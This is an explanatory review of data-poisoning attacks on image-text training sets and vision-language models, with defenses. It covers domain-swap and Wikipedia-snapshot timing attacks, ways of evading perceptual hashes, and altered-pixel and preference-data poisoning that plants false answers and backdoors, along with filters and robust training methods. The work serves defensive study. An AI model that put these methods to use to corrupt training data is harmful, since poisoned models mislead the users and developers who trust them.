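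A domain buyer can replace the image but not its caption, so this attack is better suited to false labels than to false knowledge. No caption from 2022 contains the word "bixonimania", so the buyer could not have taught an encoder that word. Someone with a forged chart would need an image address whose caption already fits, perhaps "unemployment rate by year". The chart and caption would then be matched poison. If a developer rewrites the captions after the download, the "apple" attack would probably fail, but the forger would no longer need to find a fitting caption.

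Carlini and colleagues tested an encoder on its own, so it is not known whether the false label would survive the further training used to build an assistant on it.

### Wikipedia's timetable

The same researchers describe a second weakness, which they call frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia editors often remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit would rarely reach a training set if developers copied pages at random times. But Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and offers complete copies, or snapshots. Copying of the English Wikipedia begins on the 1st and 20th of each month, takes nearly a day, and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An outsider can therefore predict when the copying will reach a particular article, usually to within half an hour. A false edit made shortly before that time stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the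 live page an hour later.

This affects pictures too, because a photograph's caption is part of the article's text. A Wikipedia editor can therefore change the caption of a real photograph, whereas someone who buys an expired domain can change only the picture.

Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. They based this on the errors in their predictions and 18 months of records of how fast editors had reversed earlier changes. The estimates were higher for 22 of 35 other languages, reaching 25.3 percent. An attacker would do much worse across the whole site, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. The figures are more useful as a rough chance of success for a single article, and someone trying to plant one false caption could try again at the next snapshot.

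Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when an article will be copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the copying took 24 hours, an average false edit would have about a 10 percent chance (2.5/24) of getting into the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By the researchers' figures, editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. Neither remedy helps much with articles that few people watch, or with false captions that look reasonable to editors. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report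 a change to the schedule.

### Exact and approximate fingerprints

Dataset builders can guard against swapped pictures by adding a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint computed from the file, to the dataset's table. The download program then computes the hash of each picture it receives and discards the picture if its hash doesn't match the one in the table.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 changes if a single bit of the file changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same SHA-256 hash. Rejecting every picture whose hash differs from the original's stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely compressed again, resized or replaced with a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million original pictures in CC-3M were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the hash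 of the original file. An exact check would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, or 62 percent of those still available, presumably almost all of them harmless.

A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it records roughly what a picture looks like. *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (2016) describes a simple version called dHash. The program shrinks the picture to 9 by 8 pixels, converts it to gray, and compares each pixel with its right-hand neighbor. It writes 1 if the left pixel is brighter and 0 if not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. Here is one row, with invented brightness values:

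| Picture | Brightness of the nine pixels | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| original | 200, 180, 190, 150, 140, 160, 120, 110, 100 | 10110111 |
| same picture, compressed again | 201, 179, 191, 149, 141, 160, 119, 111, 99 | 10110111 |
| different picture | 90, 40, 60, 50, 20, 70, 65, 30, 10 | 10110111 |

Compression shifts the values slightly but leaves the order of neighbors intact, so the hash stays the same. But in the third row, a much darker picture with different contents also gets the same bits. Two unrelated photographs would rarely agree in all eight rows by accident, but a forger can adjust a picture until they do. It is even simpler to hide a small local change, such as one altered digit in a large chart, because the 72 gray pixels barely change and the hash probably stays the same.

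The more common pHash is calculated differently but has a similar purpose. *WasteBench* (2026) used it to look for duplicates in collections of waste photographs, which works well when nobody is trying to manipulate the hashes. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) lists several attacks on perceptual hashes. In one, a person alters a forbidden picture until it no longer matches a blocklist. In another, they make a different picture match a given hash. A domain buyer would need the second attack, because the download program keeps only pictures that match. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a perceptual hash would not meaningfully prevent poisoning, but it would stop a buyer who swaps in an unaltered picture, as in the "apple" test.

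### Which datasets and tools check

When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two small face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes, and few people used the hashes. Among the six most popular download scripts for each, the researchers found one that could check them. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. After the researchers contacted them, dataset builders added SHA-256 hashes to CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

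A published hash protects only people whose software checks it, and most people use img2dataset, which produced about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the tool. As of October 2026, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every picture it downloads but compares it with the published hash only if the user turns on a separate option. The tool's page recommends this option to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it also rejects some good pictures. CommonPool's table includes an image hash for every row, and DataComp's script downloads the pictures with img2dataset. DataComp's instructions do not mention a hash check, so unless the script turns the option on, participants train on pictures that have not been checked against those hashes.

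The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. They compared the attack to SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases that still works wherever programmers neglect a known defense. The reviewers are right that the cryptography is routine, but the CC-3M figures show that people who turn the check on lose most of their data, in return for protection against an attack that nobody has caught in use. LAION made its hashes optional for LAION-400M because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

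Companies that crawl the web themselves and save each picture with its caption give a domain buyer no time to replace the picture in between. Few disclose enough about their data to show whether they do this. A dataset builder who starts from Common Crawl's archived pages and downloads the pictures months later does give a buyer that time, and can't use hashes to detect a replacement because nobody hashed the pictures before the download.

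The date of the hash also matters for LAION-5B. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, and states that its hashes keep unknown pictures out of training sets built from its links. LAION computed those hashes in March 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues, but the pairs come from web pages that Common Crawl had collected by September 2022. Since LAION had discarded its first copies of the pictures, it presumably hashed a later download. If so, any picture that someone substituted between the two downloads has a valid hash, and the check would reject the original.

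Even a hash taken on the first day shows only that the file has not changed since. If someone had hashed the bixonimania photograph when the preprint went online, every later copy of that file would have passed the check.

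## Poisoned pairs in which picture and caption agree

A model can learn something false even from pairs in which picture and caption agree. In the "apple" test, by contrast, the domain buyer could only put a wrong picture next to an old caption, and anyone who opened one of those rows would have seen the mismatch.

### Wrong captions in an encoder's training data

The earliest poisoned pairs had captions that did not match their pictures. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP-type encoders on Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million pairs. They chose a photograph at random and added it to the training data several times, each time with a caption about something unrelated, such as a basketball game. With three such pairs, the encoder gave the photograph the false label 40 percent of the time. Backdoors needed more poisoned pairs because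 a backdoor has to work on any picture that carries the attacker's patch. With 300 patched pictures, about half of the attempts succeeded.

Contrastive training can bring the vectors of a picture and a caption closer together by moving either one, but this attack works only if the picture's vector moves. If one picture appears with many different captions, moving the picture's vector is the simplest way to lower the loss.

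Mismatched pairs can survive in web-scale data because nobody reads millions of captions. Developers choose the smaller instruction-tuning datasets more carefully, and a reviewer would probably delete a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball.

### A true caption on an altered photograph

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed for that later stage. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels of, for example, a photograph of a salad. A person still sees the same salad, but the visual encoder turns the image into nearly the same vector as a photograph of a hamburger. The caption describes a healthy meal full of vitamins, which is true of the salad.

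In an example with invented numbers, an encoder describes each picture with two numbers and places salads at (1, 0) and hamburgers at (0, 1). The altered salad might land at (0.1, 0.9), which is 0.14 from the hamburgers and 1.27 from the other salads. The language model receives only this vector, not the pixels, so it learns to respond to a vector close to the hamburgers' with words about vitamins. When a user later uploads an ordinary photograph of a hamburger, with no patch or other trigger, the encoder produces a similar vector and the model calls the food healthy.

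In these experiments, the visual encoder stayed fixed while the rest of the model was trained, as is common in instruction tuning. The encoder's features for the altered salad image therefore stayed close to those for hamburger images throughout training.

A reviewer who compares a picture of a salad with a sentence about a salad finds that they match. The false association exists only in the encoder's vectors, which the reviewer does not see. Xu and colleagues had eleven people judge the trained models' answers, but they did not ask anyone to search a dataset for the poisoned pairs. The claim that people would miss the altered pictures is based on how small the changes are and on the examples printed in the paper.

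### Hamburgers, warning lights and video games

Xu and colleagues tried four false associations, each linking one subject to another. In each case, the poisoned pairs showed the second subject with a matching caption, and the test used 200 new, unaltered pictures of the first subject.

| Picture the user shows | False answer | Picture in the poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
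| check-engine light | low-fuel light | low-fuel light |
| hamburger and fries | healthy food | healthy meals |
| child playing a video game | good for physical health | children playing sports |

They added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs to 3,500 clean ones and trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on the mixture. On the first two tasks, the attack succeeded over 60 percent of the time with about 30 poisoned pairs. With more than 50, the model identified Trump as Biden over 95 percent of the time and misread the engine light over 80 percent of the time. Its scores on two standard visual question answering tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the attack.

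The other two tasks are harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5 described video games as good for physical health on about half of the test pictures even when trained only on clean data, so a success rate of 60 percent on that task would be a small effect. For a second model, MiniGPT-v2, the paper reports success above 50 percent with about 50 poisoned pairs. For video games, that result means little unless MiniGPT-v2 gave this description much less often than LLaVA-1.5 after training on clean data.

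The hamburger answers also raise doubts about what the model learned. Shown a hamburger and fries, a poisoned LLaVA-1.5 replied that the food "consists of fresh vegetables, including tomatoes, cucumbers, and lettuce", and it mentioned broccoli when shown another such meal. These answers describe a different meal, so the model seems to have misperceived the food rather than learned that hamburgers are healthy. One of the printed video-game answers is closer to a false belief, since it correctly names the activity and then describes it as improving reflexes and motor skills. Asking the model, without a picture, whether hamburgers are healthy would help to separate the two explanations, but every test question came with a picture.

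An attacker may not know which model a developer will train. When Xu and colleagues altered the pictures with a different model's encoder and then trained LLaVA-1.5 on them, the attack weakened but generally still worked. It succeeded more often with more poisoned pairs, except on the hamburger task when the pictures had been altered with MiniGPT-v2's encoder. The attack remained effective on three of the four tasks after all the training pictures went through JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Random cropping and resizing did not stop it on any task.

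### Correct preferences, false answers

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, applied a related idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common kind of preference training, and tested it on newer open models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. Each DPO example holds a picture, a question, a better answer a⁺ and a worse answer a⁻. If p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, the loss is

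$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p(a^+)}{p_0(a^+)} - \log\frac{p(a^-)}{p_0(a^-)}$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scale. At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, m rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

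In one of the poisoned examples, the picture shows Joe Biden and the question asks who this is. The answer marked as better names Biden, and the one marked as worse names Donald Trump. An honest annotator would make the same choice. Only the photograph has been changed, again too slightly for a person to notice. Each example shifts the model's weights during training, and the altered pixels steer that shift toward the one that would make the model identify Trump as Biden.

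The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-2B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, gave the false answer about new, unaltered pictures.

| Poisoned examples | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of poison | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| none (clean training) | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| correct preferences, random noise in the picture | 2.5% | 0% | 1% |
| correct preferences, picture altered to imitate another's vector | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
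| correct preferences, picture altered to steer the weights | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98% |
| unaltered picture, preferences openly swapped | 83.8% | 64% | 98.5% |

The fourth row of results shows that the new attack did about as well as swapping the answers outright, although a reviewer could spot the swap. The third row shows that the principle behind the salad photographs hardly worked in preference training.

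Jian and Yang had 12,283 clean examples, so a poisoning rate of 2 percent means about 246 poisoned examples, and 5 percent means about 614. They took the 614 examples for the car task from only 232 photographs, so removing near-duplicates would probably leave fewer poisoned examples.

They also repeated the junk-food task. With 2 percent poison, Qwen3-VL-2B called junk food healthy in 97 percent of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 87 percent and InternVL3.5-8B in 48.5 percent. At 5 percent poison, the rate for InternVL3.5-8B rose to 73.5 percent. The results for this task include no unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much the poison raised each rate.

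These rates assume the attacker has the exact weights the developer starts from, which is realistic for an open model because anyone can download it. When Jian and Yang prepared the pictures on Qwen3-VL-2B and trained three other models on them, the rates on the identity and color tasks fell to between 12.5 and 59 percent. The attacker must also get examples, each with a better and a worse answer, into the preference data. A contributor to a shared preference dataset could do this, but someone who can only publish web pages has no obvious way to.

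Poisoned pairs that match can also plant a backdoor. *CBV* (2026) reports backdoors in four vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL, that were about as effective as earlier ones made with mismatched pairs. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, describe a backdoor that makes a model answer a question the attacker chose in advance instead of the user's. If a driving system asks for the closest object, the model might name the second closest. The answer fits the scene, so it looks like an ordinary mistake. But the *Phantasia* attacker supplies the model and controls its training, so the work is weak evidence of what a forger could do by placing pictures online.

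### A forged chart with an honest caption

A forger without any of these skills could publish a made-up chart in which sales double and caption it "bar chart showing sales doubling from 2024 to 2025". The caption matches the picture, so this is also matched poison if the forger intends it for training, but a person who knows the real figures could see that the chart is false. The forger doesn't need to know anything about the encoder. Compression doesn't weaken the attack as long as the bars remain legible, and the same file can go into any model's training data.

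Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jian and Yang tested such forgeries. In the closest experiment, Jian and Yang trained the three other models on the selected examples with unaltered photographs, and the false answers appeared in at most 0.5 percent of cases. This shows that the altered pixels caused the effect. It does not show that forgeries are harmless, because the unaltered photographs really did show Biden, blue cars and green lights, so those examples contained nothing false to learn.

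A model that sees the forged chart again and reports that sales doubled has read it correctly, so its answer doesn't show whether training gave it a false belief. To test that, a researcher would have to ask about the company's sales without showing a chart, or show a genuine chart with falling bars and see whether the model still reports a rise. Some of what the model learns from predicting captions could carry over to questions without a picture, since the same language model handles both. But the model might learn only how to read bar charts, as it would from a genuine chart.

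The bixonimania experiment does not settle this. The effect of a forged chart probably also depends on what other training data covers the same subject. A forged chart of national unemployment would be one source among thousands of accurate reports, whereas a forged chart of a small company's sales might be the only source on them. The altered photographs, however, produced false answers even about subjects that are well covered in training data, such as Donald Trump.

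### Fifty pairs or 1.4 percent

The hamburger and warning-light experiments used very small datasets. Fifty poisoned pairs beside 3,500 clean ones come to

$$\frac{50}{3{,}500} \approx 0.0143 = 1.4\%$$

A poisoned share of 1.4 percent is about 5,800 times the share used for each target in the LAION test with 1,000 swapped images. If success depends on the share of poisoned pairs, an attacker would need about 5.8 million of them to reach 1.4 percent of LAION-400M, or about 340,000 for the 24 million training samples in FineVision. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, 50 might be enough in either dataset.

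For text models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The number needed may stay nearly constant because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

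Some experiments on image-text pairs point the same way. The table puts them beside the results for text.

| Training | Held constant | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| text models, from scratch | 250 poisoned documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | similar success |
| text model, fine-tuning | number of poisoned examples | 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples | little change |
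| CLIP-type encoder, backdoor | 300 patched pictures | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | little change |
| CLIP-type encoder, backdoor | 75 patched pictures | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | weaker at 2 and 3 million |
| CLIP-type encoder, poisoned captions | share of poisoned pairs | size of the dataset | success rises, then levels off |

The two rows on patched pictures come from Carlini and Terzis, who measured how similar the encoder's outputs are for unrelated pictures that carry the patch. With 300 patched pictures, the backdoor did not weaken as the dataset grew and their share fell from 0.6 to 0.01 percent, even though the encoder stayed the same size. But 75 were enough only up to a million pairs, so the number needed probably rises with the size of the dataset, though much more slowly. The last row comes from *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its success rate changed as the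 dataset grew, whereas it would have stayed level if the share alone decided the outcome.

The attack on a single photograph fits neither rule. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million succeeded 40 percent of the time. In another dataset, YFCC, 15 among 15 million succeeded only 20 percent of the time, although the share was the same and the number was five times as high. Differences between the datasets may explain part of this. When Yao and colleagues trained on a million pairs from each source, one of their backdoors needed 250 poisoned pairs in YFCC to work as well as it did with 75 or fewer in Conceptual Captions. They suspect that YFCC's noisier captions make any false association harder to learn.

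There is less evidence for vision-language models that answer questions. Xu and colleagues always used 3,500 clean pairs, and Jian and Yang always used 12,283 clean examples, so adding poison raised both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data, and the effects of the two can't be separated. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers that performed poorly in LLaVA-1.5 at a 1 percent share worked consistently at about 5 percent. If the dataset's size stayed the same, the number of poisoned examples also rose, so this result has the same ambiguity.

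Attacks without a trigger may also behave differently as the dataset grows. A trigger phrase or patch is rare by design, so clean data almost never contradicts what the model learns about it, however large the dataset is. Hamburgers are common, so a dataset a hundred times as large would contain roughly a hundred times as many accurately described hamburger photographs, each of which works against the false association. Fifty altered salad photographs might then not be enough. The near-constant number of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues found is evidence about backdoors, and they caution that more complex behaviors may need more data.

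They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

A direct test would keep the 50 altered salad photographs and increase the clean pairs from 3,500 to 35,000 and then 350,000, both with and without ordinary hamburger photographs among the added pairs. If the attack weakened only when the hamburgers were included, contradiction by accurate captions would matter more than dilution by unrelated pairs. It would then be easier to plant false claims about an invented disease than about a familiar food, because no accurate captions about the disease exist.

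## Filters and training methods tested on poisoned image-text data

Dataset builders discard most of the image-text pairs they collect, but they filter for quality, so they remove a poisoned pair only if it shares a fault with ordinary bad data. Researchers have also developed defenses specifically against poisoning, mostly for CLIP-type encoders. Nearly all of these defenses rely on a trigger or a mismatch between image and text, which are both absent from a forged chart whose caption repeats its false figure.

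### The usual cleaning steps

A domain blocklist removes every image-text pair from the sites it lists, whether the pair is true or false, but misses forgeries on other sites. The posts about the invented eye disease appeared on Medium and Preprints.org, which also host much legitimate material, so few dataset builders would block either. An attacker can also buy an expired domain, which has probably never been on a blocklist.

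Removing duplicates works against the identical pictures in the "apple" test, but not against forgeries that differ enough from one another. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently accidental case in Conceptual Captions. Similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles appear 798 times with the same caption, making up about 0.03 percent of the data. From an encoder trained on this set, the researchers reconstructed a small pattern that acts as a trigger. When they added it to unrelated photographs, the encoder gave the birthday-cake answer 92 percent of the time. The figure was 99 percent for a public encoder trained on the larger Conceptual 12M. A filter for exact copies would keep these similar pictures, but a limit on repeated captions would have removed most of them.

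The next step is usually to apply a threshold to the CLIP score, such as the 0.1 used for WAON. The scores below are invented.

| Picture | Text | CLIP score | At a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog | "a basketball game" | 0.05 | dropped |
| real photo of an old flood | "today's flood in the town center" | 0.26 | kept |
| genuine chart of falling sales | "our results for last year" | 0.22 | kept |
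| forged chart of doubling sales | "sales doubled in 2025" | 0.33 | kept |

In this example, a stricter threshold of 0.3 would drop both the miscaptioned flood image and the genuine chart but keep the forged chart. A forger can write a caption that closely matches the image, whereas honest alt text is often vague. CLIP-type encoders also respond to words printed in a picture, so a heading that repeats the caption probably raises the score further.

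Even for mismatched poison, the threshold is hard to choose. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) point out in *Better Safe than Sorry* that the best value differs between attacks, and that the encoder that computes the scores must be free of poison. The encoder that the forger attacked places the altered salad photographs, described earlier, near hamburgers, so their captions about healthy food might score lower than a human reviewer would expect. A different encoder might give them normal scores.

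Some builders also use software that reads the words inside a picture. A filter that drops pictures whose printed words repeat the caption would remove the forged chart, along with genuine charts, book covers and street signs. A less drastic option is to pass the words to a text filter, which could catch "bixonimania" today if someone added the word to a list, but nobody would have listed it in early 2024. Neither method can check whether a number on a chart is correct, and a staged photograph may contain no words.

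### When a model writes the captions

Generated captions defeat most mismatched poison, but they may still include a forged chart's false claim if they are detailed enough. "A bar chart with two blue bars" leaves out the claim, while "a bar chart showing sales doubling from 2024 to 2025" repeats it. Builders usually want detailed captions because models learn more from them, but such captions are also more likely to repeat the false claim. A caption could attribute the claim to the chart instead of stating it as fact, for example "a chart that claims sales doubled", but nothing in particular would lead a captioning model to use this wording for one chart and not another.

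The captioning model can also introduce errors. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) describes earlier work in which an attacker poisons a captioning model and so corrupts the training data of later image generators. The same attack could corrupt a vision-language model's training data. Suppose a captioning model has learned to call hamburgers healthy, and one in a thousand of MONET's 103.8 million pictures shows a hamburger. The dataset would then contain about 104,000 false captions, even if no attacker had added any images. Removing duplicates would not help, because the photographs are genuine and all different. MONET's builders used captions from several models, which would help if they compared the captions and the models did not share the same fault.

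### Poisoned pictures with unusual neighbors

Huang and colleagues look for poison with a method that statisticians have long used to find outliers. They first train an encoder on the suspect data, poison included. They then turn each picture into a vector, draw a random batch of about a thousand, and measure how far each picture is from its nearest neighbors in the batch. For a picture q, one of their scores is

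$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where N_k(q) is the set of q's k nearest neighbors and d_k is the distance from a picture to its own k-th nearest neighbor. Suppose that k is 16, that a poisoned picture's sixteenth neighbor is 0.9 away, and that for each of its neighbors the same distance is 0.3. The score is 0.9/0.3, or 3. An ordinary picture in a crowd of similar ones scores about 1.

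This works because training groups pictures with the same patch together, far from clean pictures, but few of them appear in any one batch. If 0.01 percent of the data is poisoned, a patched picture in a batch of 1,024 has a 90 percent chance of being the only one, in which case its nearest neighbors are distant clean pictures.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Conceptual Captions, but they could download only 2.3 million of its 3.3 million pairs because many web addresses no longer worked. The detection figures below are the chance that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two visual encoder designs.

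| Attack | Encoder | Share of poison | Attack success | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch, wrong caption | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 99.9% |
| patch, wrong caption | ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| patch, matching caption | ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95% | 97.1% |
| patch, matching caption | ViT-B/16 | 0.07% | 19% | 71.5% |
| one photo, wrong captions | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 99.96% |
| one photo, wrong captions | ViT-B/16 | 0.01% | 100% | 98.5% |

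A detection figure of 97.1 percent is less precise than it sounds. It means that, on average, 2.9 percent of the clean pairs, or about 67,000, rank above a given poisoned pair. Builders therefore have to throw out many good pairs to remove the bad ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10 percent and trained again, attack success fell below 1 percent for most attacks. The encoder's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, probably because much of what they removed was worthless anyway, such as placeholders that read "this image is no longer available". (A hash check at download would also have removed those.)

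Matching poison was much harder to find with ViT-B/16, but it also did little damage to that encoder. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what remains. The search takes 15 minutes on four data-center GPUs, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the encoder that supplies the vectors. Training on the cleaned data takes a similar number of GPU-hours.

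In this test, even the pairs with matching captions had a patch, a small square added to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. A forged chart has no such mark and lies at an ordinary distance from its neighbors, which are genuine charts with similar headings. The same is probably true of a generated photograph of pink eyelids in a set with many photographs of eyes.

### Giving each picture another caption

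Other defenses change the training instead of removing pairs beforehand. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP, which keeps a large pool of randomly chosen captions. During some passes through the data, it replaces each picture's caption with the one in the pool that best matches the picture. A photograph of a bus gets another caption about a bus, and a dog captioned "a basketball game" will usually get one about a dog. RoCLIP also crops and recolors pictures and varies the captions, which makes it harder for the encoder to learn an exact poisoned combination.

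The borrowed captions are less precise. A picture of a rare orchid may be paired with "a pink flower", which is probably one reason RoCLIP can reduce accuracy. A forged chart might get a caption about some other chart, so the encoder would learn less about its false figure. The encoder would also learn less about the correct figure in a genuine chart.

The optimal-transport method of Zhang and colleagues, called OTCCLIP, also replaces captions but compares them with the picture in more detail. RoCLIP represents a whole picture by one vector and a whole caption by another. OTCCLIP divides the picture into patches and the caption into words, then calculates how cheaply the patches can be assigned to the words. Leaving out a term that speeds up the calculation, the cost is

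$$M = \min_T \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1 - s_{uv})$$

where s is the similarity between patch u and word v, and T is the share of the total weight that goes from that patch to that word. The shares must use up every patch and every word. Take a picture with two patches, a bus and a street, and the caption "bus, street". If the similarity is 0.9 for the correct combinations and 0.1 for the others, the cheapest plan costs 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.1. For a caption about basketball, where every similarity is 0.1, the cost is 0.9. OTCCLIP picks the cheapest caption from a pool of 10,000 and also trains the encoder to match individual patches and words.

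Comparing images and captions in detail helps defend against captions that misdescribe the image. But this comparison would find little mismatch between a forged chart and its caption, because they agree even on the false number.

### Separating safe pairs from risky ones

Yang and colleagues argue that an encoder can learn a poisoned pair in a single pass over the data, so such pairs must be kept out of contrastive training from the start. Their method, SafeCLIP, first trains the encoder on pictures and texts separately for five passes. This groups similar pictures, such as those of dogs, and similar captions, such as those about basketball, without linking pictures to captions. The encoder then gets one pass of ordinary contrastive training at a very low learning rate, which is enough to connect large groups of pictures with the right captions but leaves poisoned pictures far from their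 false ones.

The program then measures how similar the image and text in each pair are, and sorts the pairs into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group. The safe set consists of pairs with a more than 90 percent probability of belonging to the high-similarity group. The program uses only these pairs for contrastive training, while the encoder continues to learn from the other images and texts separately. After each pass, the program measures the similarities again and enlarges the safe set by one percent of the data.

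The table shows how these methods performed against targeted poisoning of single photographs and against a backdoor with a visible patch. Accuracy is the average change, in percentage points, from an undefended encoder across ten image-recognition tests. The first two rows come from Yang and colleagues, who used all of Conceptual Captions, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues, who used a million pairs from it.

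| Defense | Targeted poisoning, before and after | Visible patch, before and after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP (all pairs) | 93.75% → 0% | 100% → 0% | −9.7 |
| SafeCLIP (all pairs) | 93.75% → 0% | 100% → 0% | +0.9 |
| RoCLIP (1 million) | 93.75% → 56.25% | 93.25% → 11.7% | −1.1 |
| SafeCLIP (1 million) | 93.75% → 6.25% | 93.25% → 0% | +1.4 |
| OTCCLIP (1 million) | 93.75% → 0% | 93.25% → 0% | +2.8 |

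Yang and colleagues used 16 target photographs, so 93.75 percent is 15 photographs and 6.25 percent is one. Zhang and colleagues' percentages are also consistent with 16 targets. The difference between SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP in the last two rows is one photograph.

RoCLIP's results differ much more between the two papers. One reason may be the amount of poison. Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.05 percent of the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 0.05 percent in one place and 0.5 percent in another. Zhang and colleagues also write that OTCCLIP reduced targeted poisoning to zero on every dataset, but their table shows 6.25 percent on MSCOCO, a smaller set of captioned photographs. They acknowledge that OTCCLIP's extra computation could limit its use on very large datasets. SafeCLIP requires a warm-up and makes each pass take about a tenth longer.

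SafeCLIP sorts pairs into a safe set and a risky set by how well picture and text match, so it should have trouble with matched poison. When Huang and colleagues tested its sorting step on patched pictures with matching captions, it detected 47 percent with one encoder and 44 percent with the other, slightly worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues report that 94.5 percent of the poisoned pictures in a similar attack were in the risky set after the warm-up, but in their tests on the same million pairs, that set held about 89 percent of all data at that stage. The attack still failed in the finished encoder. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the separate training on pictures, which keeps the few patched ones from forming a cluster.

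A forged chart has no trigger patch to disrupt. Its caption matches the image well, so the pair would probably enter the safe set before many genuine pairs with poorly written alt text.

### Repair with clean data

*CleanCLIP* (2023) describes how to repair an encoder that has already learned a backdoor. The developer trains the encoder further on clean image-text pairs, using the usual contrastive loss and an additional loss on images and texts separately, which weakens the link between the trigger patch and the false label.

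Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested this on a pretrained CLIP model with 100,000 clean pairs. The success rate of attacks using a visible patch fell from 84.5 to 4.1 percent, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand kinds of object, also fell, from 61.7 to 51.4 percent. On a larger CLIP model, attacks using a patch designed to resist such repairs still succeeded 74 percent of the time after CleanCLIP.

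According to Yang and colleagues, CleanCLIP can strengthen an attack if its supposedly clean pairs contain poison, because the additional loss groups the patched pictures together and the contrastive loss then ties the group to the false captions. A developer who can't recognize forged charts can't assemble a set free of them.

Abdelraheem and colleagues used a stronger encoder than the pretraining studies did. Before the attack, their encoder recognized 63 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 19 percent for the undefended encoder that Yang and colleagues trained on Conceptual Captions. The results for RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP come from small datasets and weak encoders, though the methods may work equally well at full scale.

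### Captions written for the attack

In most of these tests, the attacker took false captions from existing data or filled in a template. Yao and colleagues produced better captions with ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that selects captions of the false class whose other details also suit that class, then generates more in the same style. They paired each of 24 photographs with 35 of these captions, for a total of 840 poisoned pairs in a million, or 0.084 percent.

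They also planted backdoors triggered by a sentence in a search query. For these, the table gives the share of searches whose top result is a picture the attacker wanted. All figures are for Conceptual Captions.

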